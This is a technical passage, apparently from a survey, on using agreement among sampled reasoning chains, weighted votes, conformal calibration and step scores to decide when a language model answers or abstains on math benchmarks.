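Returns diminish after the second chain. Adding that chain and combining stated confidence with agreement raises the AUROC by 0.129 over one chain's stated confidence. The next three chains add 0.026, and the three after that add 0.016. On average, two chains with both signals give a higher AUROC than eight chains with either signal alone. However, the difference is only 0.002 on GSM8K, and on AIME agreement over eight chains is slightly better (0.900 against 0.895).

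The exact weighting of the two signals makes little difference, as long as both contribute. The signals overlap least when there are few chains, and they overlap less in mathematics than in other subjects, which fits the pattern of gains from combining them.

Agreement can be a weak signal for a strong model. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.597 even with eight chains, probably because the chains agreed on almost every problem, whether or not their answer was right. Del and colleagues also found that agreement worked less well for gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort than at low effort when both used the same number of tokens.

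Sampling more chains can still help after the AUROC has levelled off, because it also improves the vote. In Gu and colleagues' tests with a 10% error limit, going from 4 chains to 16 raised the share of GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered from 81% to 95%. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-Hard, the hardest of MATH's five levels, the share rose from 47% to 55%.

### Share, gap and entropy

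The leading answer's share is one of several ways to measure agreement. Another is its lead over the runner-up, and a third is the entropy of the votes, which is low when they are concentrated on few answers:

entropy = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the vote shares of the different answers. The three measures can disagree about the same ten chains:

| Votes per answer | Leader's share | Gap between top two | Entropy |
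|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.77 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.16 |

The leading answer's share is the same in the first two rows. By the gap, the first row is the least confident of the three, because the second answer is close behind the leading one. By entropy, it is the most confident, because only two answers appeared. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers gives 0.97, 0.76 and 0.84, which ranks the rows in the same order as the gap.

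The better measure depends on how the model fails. If its errors scatter over many answers, a 6–4 split suggests that the second answer has a systematic cause, so the leading answer is more doubtful than it would be if the other four votes all went to different answers. All three measures use the same counts, so a practitioner can compare their AUROCs on the labelled problems without sampling more chains. The choice doesn't matter with two or three chains, because the measures always rank the possible splits in the same order, or when the vote is unanimous, because each measure then gives its best possible score.

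### Abstaining on a weighted vote

Gu and colleagues use a weighted version of the share: the total weight of the leading answer's chains divided by the total weight of all chains. A chain with quality score q gets the weight exp(q). They take q from one of three sources:

- Perplexity: the average log-probability of the chain's tokens under the model that wrote it.
- Reward model: the rating that a reward model gives the chain.
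- Judge: the log-probability that another language model gives to "Y" when asked whether the reasoning is likely correct.

With the perplexity score, exp(q) is the length-normalised likelihood, so the answer score is the sum rule divided by the total for all answers.

They drew 16 chains for each of 1,300 problems, calibrated on 200 and tested on the rest, and averaged over 20 random splits. The paper's headline result comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a 10% error limit:

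| Rule | Problems answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 82.3% |
| Majority vote with abstention | 84% | 89.6% |
| Weighted vote | 100% | 87.4% |
| Weighted vote with abstention | 95.1% | 90.1% |

Of the 7.8 points between the first row and the last, 5.1 come from the reward model's weights and 2.7 from abstention. Per 1,000 problems, abstention withholds 49 answers, about 32 of them wrong and 17 right. The share left unanswered is only just "fewer than 5%", and another table for the same setup, apparently with different random splits, gives 5.6% unanswered and 90.4% accuracy.

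The gain also depends on a second model, which is more than five times the size of the one that solved the problems. However, a 3-billion-parameter reward model did about as well, and the larger model took only nine minutes to do the scoring, while generating the chains took about two hours.

The next table compares the three scores at the same 10% limit. Each cell gives the accuracy of the returned answers, then the share of problems answered, both in per cent.

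| Dataset and model | Plain vote | Perplexity | Judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeek 1.5B | 89.6 / 84.0 | 89.6 / 87.3 | 89.7 / 92.0 | 90.4 / 94.4 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-4-E4B | 91.4 / 97.2 | 90.5 / 94.7 | 90.9 / 95.2 | 91.4 / 98.7 |
| MATH, DeepSeek 1.5B | 80.9 / 46.5 | 77.8 / 42.9 | 80.9 / 52.3 | 80.9 / 50.1 |
| MATH, Gemma-4-E4B | 68.5 / 21.1 | 67.9 / 29.1 | 70.3 / 31.1 | 69.1 / 31.5 |
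| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 84.4 / 49.8 | 83.5 / 55.0 | 83.7 / 51.5 | 83.7 / 54.8 |

The table leaves out Qwen3-1.7B because of a fault in answer extraction. The program sometimes kept a closing marker from the model's reasoning as part of the answer, and removing it raised majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 73.0% to 90.8%. For the models shown, the correction changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less.

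The reward model let the system answer more problems than the plain vote in all five rows, the judge in four, and perplexity, a length-normalised likelihood, in three. On MATH with the DeepSeek model, perplexity was worse than the plain vote on both measures. Even before any abstention, weighting votes by likelihood cut Gemma's accuracy on MATH from 58.3% to 51.1%. Length-normalised likelihood therefore isn't a safe replacement for counting votes.

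Some of the weighted vote's advantage over plain voting comes from finer thresholds. With four chains, a plain vote share can take only four values, while the weighted share took 881 different values over the GSM8K problems. The closest the plain vote could get to a 5% limit on wrong answers without exceeding it was 1.9%, which meant answering 34% of problems. The weighted vote reached 4.1% and answered 62%.

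Weighting votes by reward can lower accuracy for a stronger model. With Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, after the extraction fault was corrected, the plain vote was right on 95.4% of problems and the reward-weighted vote on 93.8%. At a 5% error limit, the plain vote also answered slightly more problems (98% against 96%) with higher accuracy.

The judge's score is a probability, which can be far more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. When Mouzouni asked GPT-4.1 in a single call to assess its own GSM8K answers, it approved 94% of the wrong ones, though there were only 32.

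The labelled problems also have to resemble the new ones. Gu and colleagues calibrated on GSM8K with a 10% error limit and tested on MATH, where the DeepSeek model gave wrong answers to 26% of all problems and Gemma to 41%. When they calibrated on MATH and tested on GSM8K, the threshold was too strict, and Gemma answered only 9% of problems. Recalibrating on just 25 labelled MATH problems brought errors on MATH back below the limit, but the DeepSeek model then answered only 41% of problems and Gemma 19%.

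### Score separability

Abstention raises accuracy only if the threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Gu and colleagues call this condition score separability. Let Δ be the share of right leading answers that pass the threshold minus the share of wrong ones that pass. If p is the accuracy with no abstention, then

gain in accuracy = p × (1 − p) × Δ / (share of problems answered)

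Suppose a vote is right on 80% of problems, and a threshold keeps 95% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, so Δ = 0.5. The system answers 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 85% of problems. Accuracy rises by 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.85 = 0.094, from 80% to 89.4%. If the threshold kept 85% of both kinds, the system would still leave 15% of problems unanswered, but accuracy would stay at 80%.

Unlike the AUROC, Δ measures the separation only at the threshold in use. A score can have a good AUROC and still be useless at a strict threshold if the wrong answers that remain are the most confident ones. For the same reason, raising the threshold improves accuracy only when it removes a larger share of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones.

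The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the model gets about half the problems right. In the tests with the reward model and a 10% error limit, abstention added 29.8 points for Qwen3-8B on MATH-Hard, where the vote alone was right 53.4% of the time, and 0.5 points for Gemma on GSM8K, where the vote alone was right 90.7% of the time. The error limit also explains part of this difference, because Gemma's vote was wrong on 9.3% of problems, so it already met the limit and needed hardly any abstention.

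A practitioner can estimate all the quantities in the formula from the labelled problems, and so can predict the gain before using the system. For MATH-Hard, the predicted gain was 28.3 points, close to the observed 29.8.

### Certifying the leader by sampling alone

Without labelled problems, a system could keep sampling until it is nearly certain which answer the model gives most often. Mouzouni derives a rule that does this with at most a 5% chance of certifying the wrong leader, however many different answers the model can give. After k samples, it stops if the gap between the top two answers is larger than

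3 × √( ln(2k(k + 1) / 0.05) / (2k) )

The gap can't exceed 1, its value when every sample agrees. The required gap is 1.94 at k = 10, 1.002 at k = 52 and 0.994 at k = 53, so even a unanimous run can't stop before the 53rd sample. If the leading answer has 70% of the votes and its rival 30%, the rule needs about 450 samples.

The rule is strict because the system checks after each sample, so the rule must hold at every possible stopping point. Its factor of 3 also allows for sampling error in both the leader's share and the rival's. With a budget of 20 samples, the rule never stops early. Mouzouni also tried a looser rule that can stop after nine samples, but it has no guarantee.

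A narrower test can require far fewer chains. Suppose the system draws exactly five and certifies the answer only if all five agree. An answer that isn't the model's most frequent one has a probability of at most 0.5, so the chance that all five chains agree on such an answer is at most 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This test is inconclusive if any chain disagrees, and it doesn't allow repeated checks as more chains arrive. The figure of 53 is therefore specific to Mouzouni's rule and isn't a minimum for every form of certification.

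Either way, the certificate covers only which answer the model gives most often, not whether that answer is right.

### When every chain repeats the same mistake

A threshold on agreement cannot distinguish a correct majority from an equally large wrong one. If the wording of a problem leads 95% of a model's chains to the same wrong answer, that answer has the same share as the right answer on a problem where 95% of chains are correct. The gap between the top two answers and the entropy are also the same if the other answers are spread in the same way.

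Labelled problems can be used to measure how often a leading answer with a high share is wrong. If 50 of them have a leading share of 0.95 or more and the leading answer is wrong on six, answers with that much agreement are right about 88% of the time. A share of 0.95 therefore shouldn't be treated as 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues found that on 35 of 1,300 MATH problems, all 16 of Qwen3-14B's chains agreed on an answer that the grading program marked wrong. Each of these answers has a share of 1 under any weighting, so the system can exclude them only by abstaining on every problem. A calibration set of 200 problems contains about five such answers, while a 3% error limit allows five wrong answers and a 2% limit allows three. The system therefore abstained on every problem in half of the random splits at 3%, and in 90% of them at 2%.

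At least 24 of the 35 answers were correct but in a form the program rejected, such as −1/4 where the reference was −0.25, or the letter of the right option instead of its value. That leaves at most 11 shared mistakes, or 0.8% of the problems. It is therefore worth reading any confident errors found during calibration before concluding that the model or the score has failed.

Shared errors can also come from how a system handles unfinished chains. Gu and colleagues stopped Qwen3-1.7B after 4,096 tokens on MATH, and if a chain had no final answer, the program used the last number in the text. In one problem, 15 of the 16 chains ran out of tokens, and the last number in eight of them was "1". Two chains gave the right answer, 501, and one of those had finished. The system abstained on this problem because the weighted vote was too split. But for 37% of the wrong answers it returned at a 10%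 limit, most of the winning votes came from unfinished chains that ended on the same number. Treating unfinished chains as having no answer would prevent these errors.

A vote share is more suitable than a ranking by votes for deciding when to abstain, because it keeps the strength of agreement. Mouzouni calibrates on the position of the right answer in the ranking, so a leader with ten votes out of ten counts the same as one with four. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, with ten samples per problem and a 10% limit, the calibrated position was 1. The system therefore returned every leading answer, even when the vote was split, and 95.6% of these answers were right. On MMLU the position was 2. Each unanimous problem then received a warning that the right answer might not be among the samples, because there was no answer in second place. The warning appeared on 89% of problems.

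### Thresholding a product of step scores

The methods so far compare final answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* instead uses scores for the steps within each chain. Another language model rates from 0 to 1 how likely each step is to be correct, assuming all the earlier steps are correct. The method multiplies these ratings and accepts the chain if the product is at least a threshold τ.

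If the ratings were accurate probabilities, the product would be the chance that every step is right. Three steps rated 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 give 0.84. Ten steps rated 0.95 each give 0.60, so the product penalises length here too. Real ratings are not that accurate, so the method sets τ using labelled problems.

At the time of use, the system samples from the model's own distribution restricted to chains that pass. Some problems may have no such chains, so the method adds abstention as an extra response with a small fixed probability β, and this response always passes. If a share a of the model's chains pass, the probability of abstaining is

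β / (β + (1 − β) × a)

With β = 0.05, the system abstains 12% of the time when 40% of chains pass, 84% of the time when 1% pass, and always when none do. It therefore abstains more often as fewer chains pass, without a separate threshold for abstaining.

Calibration reuses one batch of ordinary samples for every value of τ. Suppose the model writes 20 chains for a labelled problem, and 8 pass the threshold, of which 2 are wrong. The estimated chance of returning a wrong chain is 0.95 × (2/20) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 8/20), or 22%. If a stricter threshold removes three right chains but keeps both wrong ones, the estimate rises to 33%. To correct for such increases, the procedure replaces the estimated risk with a version that cannot increase as τ rises.

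The resulting guarantee limits the average error and counts an abstention as no error, much like the limit in *Pause and Reflect*. But the system returns one sampled chain and ignores how many others reach the same answer.

The experiments covered MATH problems and short biographies. In both, the error rate tracked the chosen target, and the responses were more useful than those from an earlier method that deletes doubtful claims after the model has written them. The advantage was largest where claims depend heavily on one another, as in a mathematical solution, where deleting one step can leave the rest without support. The experiments don't show whether step scores would work better than abstaining based on vote share, because the comparison is with deletion.
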